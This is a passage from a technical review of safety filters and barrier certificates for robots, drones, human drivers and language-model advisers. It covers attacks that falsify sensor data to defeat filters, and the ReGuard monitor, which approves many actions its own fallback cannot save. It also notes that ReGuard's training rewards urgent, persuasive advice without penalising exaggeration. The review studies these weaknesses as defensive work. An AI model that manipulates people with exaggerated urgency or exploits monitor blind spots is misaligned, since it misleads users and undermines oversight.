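In the game, a crude way to deter people from stepping out is for the car to sometimes fail to stop. With the invented payoffs, a failure rate above about 1 in 5,000 makes stepping out no longer worthwhile. No safety certificate can allow that, so the deterrent has to come from elsewhere, such as the fences and fines that Millard-Ball discusses. Those also restrict people who were not exploiting the car.

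A controller can be more assertive in some ways without becoming less safe. For example, a car can move off promptly when it has the right of way, or use a larger γ in its safety filter, without changing the action bound. The changes Ludwick describes don't show whether Waymo also altered what its cars assume about other people. Bindley cites the company's figure that its cars have 91% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers do, but this overall rate doesn't show that either. Anyone judging a more assertive controller should ask the operator which of the controller's assumptions changed.

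### Defences against corrupted sensing

Attackers have defeated safety filters by falsifying the information the filters rely on. A certificate for the true state offers no protection if the filter acts on a false one. One defence is to consider a range of possible states and allow only actions that are safe in all of them.

Rober, Rose and How (2026), in *GUARDIAN*, do this for machines that use a neural network to estimate their state from camera images or other measurements. Their filter works as follows:

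1. Assume a limit on how much an attacker can alter each measurement.
2. Use linear bound propagation to calculate every estimate the network could have produced from the unaltered measurement. Widen this range by the network's own maximum error, so that it must contain the true state.
3. Pass the proposed action only if the next state has a non-negative safety value for every state in the range and every permitted disturbance.
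4. Otherwise, choose the action whose worst outcome over the range is best.

In the car-following example, measurement error increases the gap the car needs. At 20 m/s, with b = 6 m/s², b_L = 8 m/s² and d0 = 2 m, the car needs a gap of 10.3 m. If it knows the gap only to within 2 m and the speed of the car ahead only to within 1 m/s, it has to plan for the shorter gap and the slower car, so the measured gap must be at least 14.8 m. If the speed could be wrong by 5 m/s, the measured gap must be at least 23.3 m.

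In this example, braking is the right response for every state in the range. The proof by Rober and colleagues similarly requires that, near the edge of the safe set, changing the input in the same direction helps for every possible state. This condition fails if an obstacle may be to the left or the right, because steering away from one position means steering towards the other. The filter has to check while running that the range is small enough for the condition to hold.

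Rober and colleagues tested the filter in simulation on an aircraft that steered along a runway using camera images. When the images were altered, the aircraft left the runway without the filter but stayed on it with the filter. All 100,000 sampled trajectories consistent with the altered images also stayed on the runway with the filter. Each step took about 0.03 seconds.

A second test showed that the filter can limit its caution to the places that need it. A simulated vehicle estimated its position from its distances to four landmarks. In one arrangement of the landmarks, small errors in the distances caused large errors in position in parts of the area, and the filter kept the vehicle further from the boundary there. On a one-variable system, Rober and colleagues compared their barrier function with a simpler robust one, which assumed the same maximum error everywhere and so kept the system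 further from the boundary than necessary where the measurements were good.

The method currently works only for systems with a few state variables, because it computes the safety value function on a grid. The proof covers only systems that have a single control input or that engineers can split into such parts. The method also needs a correct limit on how much the attacker can alter. If the limit is too low, the true state may lie outside the range the controller considers possible, and the guarantee no longer holds. A very high limit may widen that range until it includes a danger in every direction, so an attacker who cannot cause a collision may still be able to stop the machine.

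## What neural certificates have achieved on robots

Robots that work alone are an easier test for neural certificates, because there is no human response to model. Neural certificates have reduced collisions and other failures in laboratory tests of these robots. But most of these tests had fewer than 40 runs, and none of the certificates in the main hardware studies had a formal proof.

### Three early claims

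In their 2022 survey, Dawson and colleagues listed three successes of neural certificates: stable walking with uncertain parameters, precise quadrotor flight through the turbulence from propellers, and provably safe control of more than 1,000 agents. All three results came from simulations.

*Reinforcement Learning for Safety-Critical Control under Model Uncertainty* (Choi, Castañeda and colleagues, 2020) simulated a two-legged robot with 14 state variables walking across randomly spaced stepping stones. The mass and inertia of the robot's links differed from those in the controller's model. A neural network learned to correct the model's predictions of how fast a Lyapunov function and a barrier function would change. The network did not represent either function, so it was not a neural certificate in the strict sense.

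In *Learning Certified Control using Contraction Metric*, Sun, Jha and Fan (2020) simulated a drone close to the ground, where the air from its propellers affects its lift. They modeled this effect with a neural network fitted to data from a real drone. The certificate was a contraction metric, which proves that a system converges to any feasible path it is given. The learned controller followed paths more accurately than the two alternatives tested. It took 0.4 milliseconds per step, compared with 3.4 seconds for a controller that planned ahead at every step.

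The claim about 1,000 agents comes from Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Safe Multi-Agent Control with Decentralized Neural Barrier Certificates*. Each simulated drone had eight state variables and a barrier function that depended on its own state and those of its neighbours. Qin and colleagues trained eight drones and copied their networks to as many as 1,024. In a simulated maze, the 1,024 drones spent 99.56% of the time in safe states, so on average four or five were in danger at any moment. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the trained networks can violate the barrier conditions at states outside the training data.

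The survey also included a hardware test in which a wheeled robot crossed an unfamiliar laboratory using lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. Its barrier function had been trained in a single simulated environment. When someone threw a new obstacle in front of it, the robot steered around the obstacle.

### Drone swarms

*GCBF+* (2024) reports the best-tested hardware result for a swarm. Its barrier function takes as input a graph whose nodes are a drone, its neighbours and nearby obstacles, so the same network works for any number of neighbours. In simulation, a network trained with eight agents had a success rate above 98% among 1,024 agents and 128 obstacles.

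The researchers then flew Crazyflies, drones small enough to fit in a hand. Six drones started in a circle, and each had to swap places with the one opposite. They did this 32 times without a collision, and another eight times with large obstacles in the way. In another test, a person moved an obstacle at random, and the drones avoided it. *Safe Multi-Agent Navigation via Constrained HJB-Informed Learning* (2025) also reports collision-free swaps by real Crazyflies, using a learned policy that needs only 1.5 MB of memory per drone.

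Zero collisions in 32 runs is compatible with a collision rate of up to 9%, at 95% confidence. *GCBF+* also includes no baseline controller in its hardware tests, so the flights do not show how often a simpler controller would have crashed.

### Legged and wheeled robots

Walking robots are harder to model than small drones because their feet repeatedly make and break contact with the ground. *Episodic Learning for Safe Bipedal Locomotion with Control Barrier Functions* (2021) describes the first experiment with control barrier functions on a real two-legged robot. Accurate models of the hardware were not available, so the researchers used learning to reduce the effect of model errors.

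By 2026, filters could handle much more dynamic movements. In *Winning a Won Game* (2026), a four-legged robot with 36 state variables had to cross a 25 cm gap, although the controller proposing its actions could only make it walk. The filter changed the targets for the robot's 12 joints 50 times a second so that it jumped, landed and stayed upright. The paper compared this filter with two others in 1,000 simulated episodes each. The robot rarely crossed the gap with a filter designed only to avoid failure. It often crossed with one designed to reach the far side, but could fall on landing. The new filter succeeded significantly more often than either. The paper also demonstrated the jump on hardware, but didn't report a failure rate for it.

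*ORN-CBF* (2025) compares methods on a physical wheeled robot avoiding randomly placed obstacles. The barrier functions were learned entirely from synthetic data. In ten runs per method, success rates ranged from 20% to 100%, and the paper's new filters did much better than the baselines.

### Filters that work from images

Some failures are hard to describe with equations. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built a filter that stops a robot arm from spilling sweets out of an open bag. The filter works on a latent state, which is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from camera images. They built it as follows:

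1. Record 1,300 movements of the arm, including 150 careful lifts and 150 spills.
2. Convert the images into latent states of 98,304 numbers each, and train a world model to predict the next latent state from recent ones and the arm's action.
3. Label the images that show a spill, and train a classifier to recognise them. The classifier's output serves as the margin l.
4. Use reinforcement learning to find the safety value function and a fallback policy inside the world model, without moving the real arm.

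When the arm is in use, the fallback policy takes over if the predicted next latent state has a safety value of 0.3 or less.

To test the filter, Nakamura and colleagues trained a deliberately bad policy that lifted the bag by its closed end. The policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. In three of those four runs, it spilled only one sweet. The filter did not hinder a good policy, which spilled one sweet in 15 runs with or without it.

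The filter also worked with bags of a different colour and with a black cloth on the table. It failed with two kinds of M&M's, which had stiffer bags and contents of different weights. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the image network recognised the new bags as similar but the world model could not predict how they would move.

A latent filter normally has to be retrained when the definition of failure changes. *AnySafe* (Agrawal et al., 2025) instead gives the filter an image of the situation to avoid, and applies this method to a real robot arm sweeping small objects across a table. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) uses a written instruction. In simulation, its filter reduced violations and partly generalised to constraints that were not in its training.

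### From simulation to hardware

No study measures how often, in general, certificates that work in simulation fail on hardware. Published demonstrations probably understate the failure rate, since researchers have more reason to publish successes. But a few studies tested the same filter both in simulation and on hardware.

In the master's thesis *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion*, Li (2026) did this with the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot 1.3 m tall. The filter changed the robot's forward, sideways and turning speeds, and the built-in controller moved the joints. Li compared filters that used a camera, lidar or both. Li tested each filter in the laboratory on the same ten arrangements of start, goal and obstacle, first as trained in simulation and then after retraining on 157 recordings from the real robot. The table shows the share of runs with a collision.

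| Sensors used by the filter | Simulation | Robot, before retraining | Robot, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 49% | 100% | 100% |
| Camera | 30% | 80% | 50% |
| Lidar | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Both | 18% | 20% | 10% |

The laboratory runs were harder because the obstacle always stood in the robot's way, so it is fairer to compare the share of collisions each filter prevented. The camera filter prevented 39% in simulation and 20% on the robot, and retraining raised the robot figure to 50%. The lidar filter prevented 59% in simulation and 70% on the robot before retraining. The camera filter did worse on hardware, probably because simulated images differ from real ones more than simulated distances do. With ten runs per filter, these percentages are rough.

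In the humanoid tests by Chen and colleagues described earlier, the value function itself also became less accurate on the real robot.

Disturbances, as well as sensing, can cause such failures. In *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025), a four-legged robot walked along a slippery, sideways-sloping ramp. A filter that assumed no disturbance consistently let the robot slide out of the safe set, while one that allowed for random disturbances kept it inside in four of five runs. The barrier function in this test was not learned, but a neural one that assumed no disturbance would have the same weakness.

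*Dynamic Safety in Complex Environments* (2025) applies one method to a four-legged robot and a humanoid, again with a computed barrier function, h, instead of a learned one. The method assumes the robot can reach any commanded velocity immediately. Both robots avoided collisions, but h briefly became negative on the humanoid, probably because a humanoid has to keep its balance and so takes longer to change speed.

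Delay matters more for fast machines. This method updates h about ten times a second. A robot walking at 0.5 m/s moves 5 cm between updates, but a car at 20 m/s moves 2 m, which is the entire margin d0 in the first car example. Large world models add to the delay. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) reports that a filter ran out of memory on a 48 GB graphics card when it used such a model to predict the results of more than 50 possible actions. The study's own filter estimates the safety value of each action without predicting the next state.

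Simulation can reveal problems with actuator limits before anyone builds hardware. The predecessor of *GCBF+* relied on a hand-made estimate of the safe states. This worked for simulated agents that could change velocity instantly, but performance fell drastically for agents with limited acceleration. *GCBF+* instead looks several steps ahead to decide which training states to label as safe.

### Verified systems and deployed systems

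None of the systems in these studies was both verified and deployed. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) gives a formal proof for a quadrotor with ten state variables, with a certificate network of two layers of 32 neurons. The proof covers a whole region of states, but the quadrotor was flown only in simulation, from ten random starting points.

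The systems tested on hardware lack such proofs. *GCBF+* calls formal verification of its networks "difficult, if not impossible", and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their filter has no formal assurances. The table compares the main recent studies.

| Study | Robot | State variables | Evidence for the certificate | Hardware runs | Failed runs | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
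| *GCBF+* | Six drones swapping places | 6 per drone | Tests | 32 | 0 | None on hardware |
| *ORN-CBF* | Wheeled robot | 3 | Tests | 10 per method | 0 for the best methods | 8 for the worst method |
| Nakamura and colleagues | Arm with cameras | 98,304 (latent) | Tests | 15 | 4 | 11 without the filter |
| Li | Humanoid with lidar and camera | Latent | Tests | 10 | 1 collision | 10 collisions without the filter |
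| *Winning a Won Game* | Four-legged robot | 36 | Tests | Demonstration | Not reported | Two other filters, in simulation |
| *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers* | Quadrotor | 10 | Formal proof | None | – | – |

The gap exists partly because the world model in the spilling experiment has millions of parameters, far more than the verified networks described earlier.

The other reason is that a proof might not hold for the real machine. *GCBF+* trained its networks on a simplified drone model that accelerates exactly as commanded, so a proof for them would still need a margin for the real drone's errors.

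### What a low collision rate shows

A robot can avoid collisions even if its certificate is invalid. Sun and colleagues found that every simulated trajectory converged under their controller, even when the contraction condition failed at some states. The certificate had helped train a good controller, but the results did not show that the certificate was correct.

Li's results show a similar gap on hardware. In training, the filters learned to treat any state within 1 m of an obstacle as a failure. With the best filters, the robot collided in only one of ten runs, but its closest approach to an obstacle averaged about 0.7 m. By the training definition, then, these filters often failed even in runs without a collision.

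Qin and colleagues tested the certificate's contribution separately by running their simulated drones with the trained controller alone, and then letting the barrier function correct its actions. With 1,024 drones in the maze, the corrections cut the share of time spent in danger from 2.59% to 0.44%. So the barrier function contained useful information that the controller had not learned, although some of its safety ratings may still have been wrong.

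A more direct test is to start the robot in states that the certificate rates as barely safe, run the fallback policy and count the failures. Nakamura and colleagues did something similar for a simulated car with three state variables, for which they could calculate exactly where a perfect controller could avoid the obstacle. From 250 such states, the fallback policy that worked from images succeeded in 240, and one that knew the true state succeeded in 246. Nobody can do this calculation for a bag of sweets, so a hardware test can only count the failures. Such tests also need many runs, because one collision in ten, as in Li's best results, is compatible with a true rate of up to 39% at 95% confidence.

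### Why the results transfer only partly to people

Installing a certificate does not change a robot's dynamics. *Neural Barriers* (2026) trained a network to predict the effects missing from its model of a 38-gram drone flying in wind. The training data came from 150 seconds of flight with an existing controller and another 150 seconds with the new one. The second flight helped because a new controller can take the drone to different states. The first recording was still valid because the wind did not react to the controller, whereas a response shift can make old recordings of people misleading.

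The other drones in a swarm are also more predictable than people. According to *GCBF+*, the barrier condition holds during use if all the other agents follow the policy from training. An engineer can ensure this by installing the same software on every drone. The hand-moved obstacle did not follow the policy, but it moved no faster than the drones, and the test did not examine how the person moving it reacted to the drones.

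Researchers can also make robots fail on purpose. Nakamura and colleagues needed recordings of spills, because a world model can only help to prevent failures that it can predict. They could spill sweets 150 times, but nobody can stage 150 collisions with pedestrians to train a filter. The M&M's result raises a further concern about filters that use images, since two pedestrians may look alike to a camera but react differently to the same car.

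Repeated tests are also less informative with people, because a person who meets the same robot ten times learns what it does. Li could test every filter on the same ten arrangements because the obstacle's behavior did not depend on earlier runs.

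## Tests with human drivers and simulated users

A safety filter can change the actions a driver proposes, so its certificate has to hold for any proposal and needs no model of the driver. For other people on the road, whose actions it cannot change, the filter needs a human response model or a bound on their actions. The human participants in the studies below were all drivers or operators whose controls the machine could correct. When the machine could only give advice, a language model simulated the person.

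### A learned filter for racing drivers

The largest of these studies, *Safety with Agency*, tested 83 people in 2025 on Assetto Corsa, a realistic racing simulator. Each participant drove a BMW racing car round the Silverstone circuit. The only other car was less powerful, which encouraged participants to overtake it. Leaving the track or touching the other car counted as a failure, after which the participant's car restarted from a standstill.

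The researchers did not have the simulator's equations, so they used reinforcement learning to train a network Q(x, u), which estimates the safety value if the car takes action u now and the best fallback actions afterwards. The filter has the same form as the one Oh and colleagues used on a four-legged robot, but without an adversary. With u_p for the driver's steering, throttle and braking, it solves

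minimise |u − u_p|² subject to Q(x, u) ≥ 0.7 V_s(x).

This is a barrier condition for a system that moves in steps. Each step may reduce the safety value by at most 30%. The filter acts 30 times a second, so the value can fall from 2 m to 1.4 m in one step and to 6 cm in a third of a second, but it cannot become negative if Q is exact.

The learned Q was approximate. At first the filter searched all actions for the permitted one closest to the driver's, and the safety results were unsatisfactory, probably because a wide search tends to find actions that the network wrongly rates as safe. The researchers then limited the search to 2,000 mixtures of the driver's action and the fallback policy's action. This worked much better, but nobody formally verified the network.

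A second filter used the same network but switched to the fallback policy only when V_s reached zero. Any difference between the two filters therefore came from how they intervened. Arrows on the screen showed the driver each correction under both filters.

### Results with the filter on

Twenty-nine participants were assigned to the smooth filter, 29 to the last-moment filter and 25 to an unassisted group. The researchers balanced the groups by self-reported driving experience. Everyone drove for five minutes without help, then ten minutes with their group's filter, if it had one, then five minutes without help again. The researchers told all participants that an AI might help them in the second session, so the unassisted group shows the effect of expecting help without receiving it.

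Drivers with the smooth filter had almost no failures, and significantly fewer per minute than the unassisted group. The difference in failures between the smooth filter and the last-moment filter was not significant. The smooth filter intervened more often than the last-moment filter (30.3% of the time versus 19.7%) but made smaller changes. On a scale where each control runs from −1 to 1, the average change to the driver's input was 0.184 with the smooth filter and 0.305 with the last-moment filter. Drivers with the smooth filter also felt more in control and were more satisfied.

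Most of the safety gain came from keeping cars on the track. Collisions with the rival also fell, but not significantly. The researchers suggest two reasons. First, they did not train against adversarial rivals, because overtaking would be impossible if the rival might swerve into the car at any moment. Second, some unassisted drivers overtook much too fast and then left the track, so their risky manoeuvres near the rival counted as leaving the track rather than as collisions.

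The study provides good evidence about the driver inside the car. It provides little about people outside it, because the rival car was controlled by a computer with fixed settings for skill and aggression. A human rival who knew that the filter would brake to avoid contact could have tried to exploit this, as the pedestrians in the game of chicken do.

*Safety with Agency* also concludes that the smooth filter does not reduce people's sense of control compared with having no filter. The evidence for this is weak because the groups were small and the conclusion relies on the difference between them not being statistically significant. A simple comparison of 29 people with 25 has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about three-quarters of a standard deviation, so the study could easily have missed a moderate loss of control.

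The questionnaire result on predictability is even less reliable. The researchers asked about each quality twice, once positively and once negatively, and measured how well the answers agreed using Cronbach's alpha, which should usually be at least 0.70. It was 0.716 for control and 0.710 for satisfaction, but only 0.175 for predictability. Participants rated the last-moment filter as significantly less predictable than the unassisted group rated its imaginary assistant, but the answers were too inconsistent for this result to mean much.

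### What happened when the help stopped

The third session tested whether drivers had come to rely on the filter. The unassisted group's average lap times fell from session to session, as expected with practice. Both filter groups were fastest in the second session and slowed in the third, when they were slightly slower than the unassisted group. None of these differences was significant.

Drivers who had used a filter could be slower in the third session, when it was off, without having lost skill. Every failure restarted the car from a standstill, so a filter that prevents failures shortens lap times. Comparing these drivers with the unassisted group in the third session is more informative, because neither group then had help. The comparison suggests that drivers learned less with a filter, but the analysis used only each participant's final lap, and one mistake can ruin a lap.

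Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) found clearer signs of this drawback with a different kind of help in *Proximal State Nudging*. They tested 30 people on a simulated race track and another 30 on parallel parking. In each task, one group practised alone, one with ordinary shared control, which gave an expert controller 80% of the weight, and one with a method designed to help people learn. Everyone drove without help before and after practice.

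The new method estimates how useful each situation is for learning as

expected score with help − expected score without help.

The difference between the driver's performance with and without help is small where the driver copes alone or where help achieves little. The controller steers the driver towards situations where the difference is large, while still trying to do the task well. On the race track, the estimated difference was largest near a tight, fast turn.

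Drivers who practised on the track with the new method improved their unassisted lap times about five times as much as those who practised with ordinary shared control. Those who practised alone improved even more, but had more than twice as many collisions while practising. In the parking task, the new method's advantage showed mainly when the car started at an angle that participants had not practised, where its users improved more than seven times as much as those with ordinary shared control.

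Each group had only ten people, and a ratio of improvements can look impressive when the smaller one is close to zero. Still, ordinary shared control kept people safe during practice but taught them little. This matters if drivers sometimes have to drive without a safety filter, for example because a sensor fails or the car leaves its operating conditions.

### Filters that follow the driver's intention

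A filter can be safe and still stop drivers from going where they want. Backup barrier functions, for example, start from a simple manoeuvre that is known to be safe, such as turning away from an obstacle. The certified set contains every state from which this manoeuvre avoids danger for the next T seconds and ends in a small set where the vehicle can stay safe. The manoeuvre respects the vehicle's limits, so a permitted input always exists. But the certified set depends on the manoeuvre, so a poor choice can rule out a route that would be safe with a different manoeuvre.

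In *A Learning-Based Framework for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, Janwani, Daş and colleagues (2023) gave a remotely driven tracked robot three such manoeuvres: turn away from the obstacle and drive forward, drive straight away from it, or turn towards it and reverse. A neural network chooses between them based on the last 0.75 seconds of the robot's motion, the driver's commands and the safety readings. A driver created the training data by pressing buttons to mark the right manoeuvre at each moment. The network's choices matched these labels 97% of the time.

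The proof holds even when the network guesses wrong, because the filter switches only if the new manoeuvre is also safe from the current state. A wrong guess can obstruct the driver but cannot cause a collision in the model. Frequent wrong guesses could still be annoying. The data contain about 20 time steps a second, so an error rate of 3% means about 36 wrong choices a minute, though many would probably come in clusters.

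In tests on the real robot, the driver steered around a traffic cone. The barrier function stayed positive and the driver always reached the goal, whereas some of the single manoeuvres kept the driver from reaching it. Janwani and colleagues do not report how many people drove the robot, and they do not compare the filters in a controlled study. The experiment shows that the method runs on hardware, but the network may have learned the habits of a few drivers.

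A related problem arises when a computer helps a remote operator control a robot arm. Many systems average the operator's and the computer's commands, and the average of two safe commands can be dangerous. If the operator steers left of an obstacle and the computer steers right, the average leads straight into it. In *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions*, Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues (2026) therefore apply a hand-designed barrier function after the averaging, when the software converts the command into joint positions.

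In a virtual-reality test with ten participants, the filter reduced the time the arm spent too close to obstacles and did not make the task harder. Participants also trusted it more and felt less interference. The solver meets the barrier condition only approximately at each step, so the filter does not strictly guarantee safety. The obstacles were objects, so this study, like the others in this group, did not test how anyone outside the system reacts.

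### A language model in place of the driver

An adviser cannot correct a driver's steering, so its safety depends on how the driver responds to its advice. Pandya and colleagues built ReGuard, one of the few attempts to learn a safety filter for language-model agents. They retrained Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, to estimate safety values and to write a safer alternative when the value is too low.

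They adapted reinforcement learning to text as follows:

1. Treat each token (a word or part of a word) as an action, and the network's score for it as a Q value.
2. Keep the safety margin unchanged while the model is writing. Update it only when the message is complete and the simulated car has moved.
3. Restrict the choice to tokens that the original model considers likely, so that the messages stay readable.
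4. When giving advice, add the safety values to the original model's own scores and choose tokens from the combination.

The simulated car travelled at 10 m/s along a track with two obstacles. At each step, the driver could steer right, straight or left. The driver was a larger language model, Llama-3.1-8B, in one of two versions. The ordinary version received the advice without special instructions. The other followed advice only if it sounded very urgent, and otherwise did something different, such as steering right when the adviser calmly said to steer left.

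The table shows the results for advice at every step and for advice only when the monitor predicted danger.

| Simulated driver | Advice | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 44.9% | 54.7% |
| Ordinary | ReGuard, when it predicts danger | 64.2% | 25.4% |
| Ordinary | Original model, every step | 82.4% | 16.6% |
| Ordinary | ReGuard, every step | 84.9% | 15.1% |
| Heeds only urgency | None | 26.4% | 67.8% |
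| Heeds only urgency | ReGuard, when it predicts danger | 41.6% | 57.1% |
| Heeds only urgency | Original model, every step | 42.9% | 56.7% |
| Heeds only urgency | ReGuard, every step | 53.3% | 46.5% |

The figures in the second row add up to only 89.6%. Either about a tenth of those runs ended without success or failure, or one of the figures is a misprint.

The experiment mainly measured persuasion, because the adviser's prompt already contained the correct action, supplied by a separate controller with full knowledge of the car's state. For the second driver, the adviser was also told that only urgent advice would work. If the two sets of runs are comparable, the original model's advice raised the ordinary driver's success rate by 37.5 percentage points by passing on the correct action, and ReGuard's training added another 2.5. Training added more for the second driver, 10.4 points, because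 that driver's response depended on how the advice was worded.

Real drivers would also need time to take in the advice. Each step lasted half a second, and the adviser could use up to 20 words. At a normal speaking rate of 150 words a minute, 20 words take eight seconds, during which the car travels 80 m. In the example prompt, the first obstacle is 26 m away and the goal is 90 m away. Even "This is very urgent. Steer right." takes more than two seconds to say.

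The simulated driver does not become less responsive to repeated warnings, because its prompt includes only the current situation and the latest advice. Even when ReGuard gave advice only if it predicted danger, it intervened in 62.1% of steps with the ordinary driver and 72.4% with the other. A person who heard urgent warnings that often would probably start to ignore them. The training does not penalize exaggeration, because it scores the adviser only on what happens to the car.

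### A monitor that trusts its fallback too much

In a separate test, ReGuard steered the car without a driver and reached the goal in 77.3% of runs, compared with 85.2% for a controller given the car's exact state. GPT-5, with minimal reasoning and no special training, reached the goal in 39.5%.

Pandya and colleagues also checked the monitor against what happened when ReGuard's own fallback took over after a proposed action. The monitor approved 99% of the actions after which the fallback kept the car safe, but it also approved 44% of those after which the fallback failed. The monitor's estimates closely matched what the best possible fallback could do, but ReGuard's own fallback performed worse.

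This is a serious weakness because the human–AI filter theorem requires the monitor to always be right about the fallback it will actually use. GPT-5 had the opposite fault, flagging 92% of the unsafe actions but approving only 2% of the safe ones. An engineer comparing monitors therefore needs both rates, as well as the rate of missed dangers for the particular fallback.

### What simulated people are good for

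Tests with simulated people cost little, and crashes can be repeated without hurting anyone. If a filter fails with a plausible simulated driver, the engineer has found a problem worth fixing before involving real people. Success is less informative, because the simulated driver may lack the behaviour that would have caused a failure.

Engineers can also use simulated people to check a design. Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025), in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, learn a simple finite-state model of human behaviour from simulations. They then treat the interaction as a game and calculate whether any controller can guarantee safety against this model. If none can, the engineer can refine the human model or change what the automation is allowed to do.

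A more detailed human model may correctly exclude behaviour that never occurs, but it may also exclude rare behaviour that the simulations missed. In both cases the calculation now finds a controller that is safe under the model, so the engineer needs data from people to tell which has happened.

### Barrier filters for text

Other researchers apply barrier functions to the text itself. A toxicity classifier gives the text a score, and the filter keeps this score below a limit. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, use

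h = limit − toxicity score,

and require h to stay above a positive margin ε. An earlier barrier filter only kept h from becoming negative, so the text could come arbitrarily close to the limit.

They model a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, as a system that changes continuously as information passes through its layers. The filter adjusts the internal representation of the first token, while the classifier scores that of the last one. The adjustment does not affect dh/dt immediately. It affects how fast dh/dt itself changes, so the filter has to act before h starts falling too quickly. To enforce the margin, Singh and colleagues use a function such as

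V(h) = log(h/(h − ε)),

which grows without limit as h approaches ε. Keeping V finite keeps h above the margin.

The tests used a toy transformer with two tokens. Across 150 runs, the score's median closest distance to the limit was 0.34 with the new filter and 0.08 with the earlier one. The new filter used about 56 times as much control effort to keep this greater distance. In 1.3% of its runs, the distance fell below the margin of 0.1, but none crossed the limit. The proof assumes that the filter acts continuously, whereas the simulation updated it in steps, which may explain why some runs fell below the margin. When an adversary disturbed the filter's adjustments, the score crossed the limit in 18% of runs at the weaker of two disturbance levels and 65% at the stronger, compared with 55% and 78% for the earlier filter.

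Singh and colleagues state that they prove nothing about deployed language models. Even a perfect certificate would cover only the classifier's toxicity score, and advice can be dangerous without being toxic, as when the chatbot in the earlier microwave example advises taking a bowl.

The filter needs a smooth classifier, so an engineer may have to replace the real one with an approximation. If the two classifiers' scores never differ by more than η, a margin of ε for the approximation leaves a margin of at least ε − η for the real classifier. The same argument would extend to harm if someone could bound the difference between the classifier's score and the harm to a reader. That difference depends on who the reader is and what they do next, which the model does not include. ReGuard comes closer to measuring harm because it measures collisions instead of wording, but only for a simulated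 driver.

### Designing a trial with people

A good trial combines the best features of these studies and adds longer exposure and deliberate attacks. The table gives a possible trial design for testing a filter that corrects a driver's actions.

| Session | Filter group | Control group | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No filter | No filter | Measure starting skill |
| 2–6, on different days | Filter | No filter | See how people adapt |
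| 7 | No filter | No filter | Test reliance on the filter |
| 8 | Filter, with a reward for causing a failure | The same, using the filter for the first time | Find weaknesses |

In sessions 2 to 6, the organisers should tell both groups that a filter may be active. They should assign people to groups at random and use a simulator or a closed track with soft obstacles.

Repeated sessions matter because ten minutes is too short for most people to learn what a filter will let them do. If drivers brake later in session 6 than in session 2, they may be leaving the braking to the filter. Session 7, with the filter off, shows how much this reliance harms their driving. It should include an unfamiliar situation, as in the parking test, and record crashes as well as lap times.

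The trial also needs about 175 participants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations in session 7. Adjusting for each person's result in session 1 can roughly halve this number if the two results have a correlation of about 0.7. To claim that a filter does not weaken people's skills, the organisers should decide in advance how large a loss would be acceptable and then show that the data rule out a larger one.

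Studies should count failures per person as well as per minute, because one reckless driver can cause many of them. By the 3/n rule, if none of 29 participants has a failure, up to about 10% of similar people might still have one in the same test.

In tests of an automated car, some participants must act as pedestrians and other drivers, whom the filter cannot override. The control group encounters a car with the old controller. In every session, the organisers record how often people's actions exceed the action bound, since an increase would reveal a response shift. The withdrawal session can use a virtual car that does not stop. If people who have grown used to the filtered car step out in front of this one more often than the control group does, the filter has made them less safe around other traffic.

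In the last session, the organisers pay participants to cause a failure. Participants with five sessions of experience may know tricks that newcomers do not, and comparing the two groups shows how much that knowledge helps. The organisers should sort the failures by whether the person stayed inside the action bound. If so, either the certificate or the rest of the assumed dynamics is wrong. If not, the proof may be correct, but the engineer now has a recorded example of an action the bound leaves out.

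## Certificates for populations and institutions

The systems described so far involve a few people at a time, but a public policy can affect millions. For a policy, the state is a summary of the whole population, such as the fraction infected with a disease or the average trust in an institution, and the input is an order, a recommendation or a rule. The closest existing example is epidemic control, where researchers derived barrier functions by hand instead of training them. This is practical because the models have only a few variables.

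### A barrier function for an epidemic

Molnár, Singletary and colleagues (2020), in *Safety-Critical Control of Compartmental Epidemiological Models with Measurement Delays*, treated COVID-19 restrictions as the input to a control system. Their simplest version uses the susceptible-infected-recovered (SIR) model. Let S be the fraction of the population that can still catch the disease and I the fraction currently infected. Then

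dS/dt = −β(1 − u)SI, dI/dt = β(1 − u)SI − γI,

where β is the transmission rate, γ is the recovery rate and u is the cut in contacts, from 0 (no restrictions) to 1 (complete isolation). To keep infections at or below I_max, the barrier function is h = I_max − I. With α(h) = kh, the barrier condition becomes

u ≥ 1 − (k(I_max − I) + γI)/(βSI).

The controller picks the smallest cut that satisfies this. Far below the limit, no cut is necessary. At the limit, the term with k vanishes and the cut must be at least

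u = 1 − γ/(βS).

With β = 0.3 and γ = 0.1 per day, and 90% of people still susceptible (S = 0.9), the required cut is 63%. It shrinks as people recover and become immune, falling to 44% at S = 0.6 and zero at S = 1/3.

A limit on hospital patients is harder to enforce, because a cut in contacts lowers infections first and admissions only later, so the input u does not appear in dh/dt. Molnár and colleagues therefore keep dh/dt + kh non-negative, since its rate of change does contain u. This works only if dh/dt + kh is non-negative when control begins, which means hospitals must not already be filling too fast. To respect several limits at once, the controller uses the largest of the required cuts.

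### How well the data fix the model

Molnár and colleagues fitted the SIR model to confirmed US cases from March to August 2020. They estimated u from mobility data on how much time people spent at home. In a simulation starting on 1 June, the controller kept current infections below 200,000 while gradually lifting all restrictions. In reality, the US had a second wave that summer.

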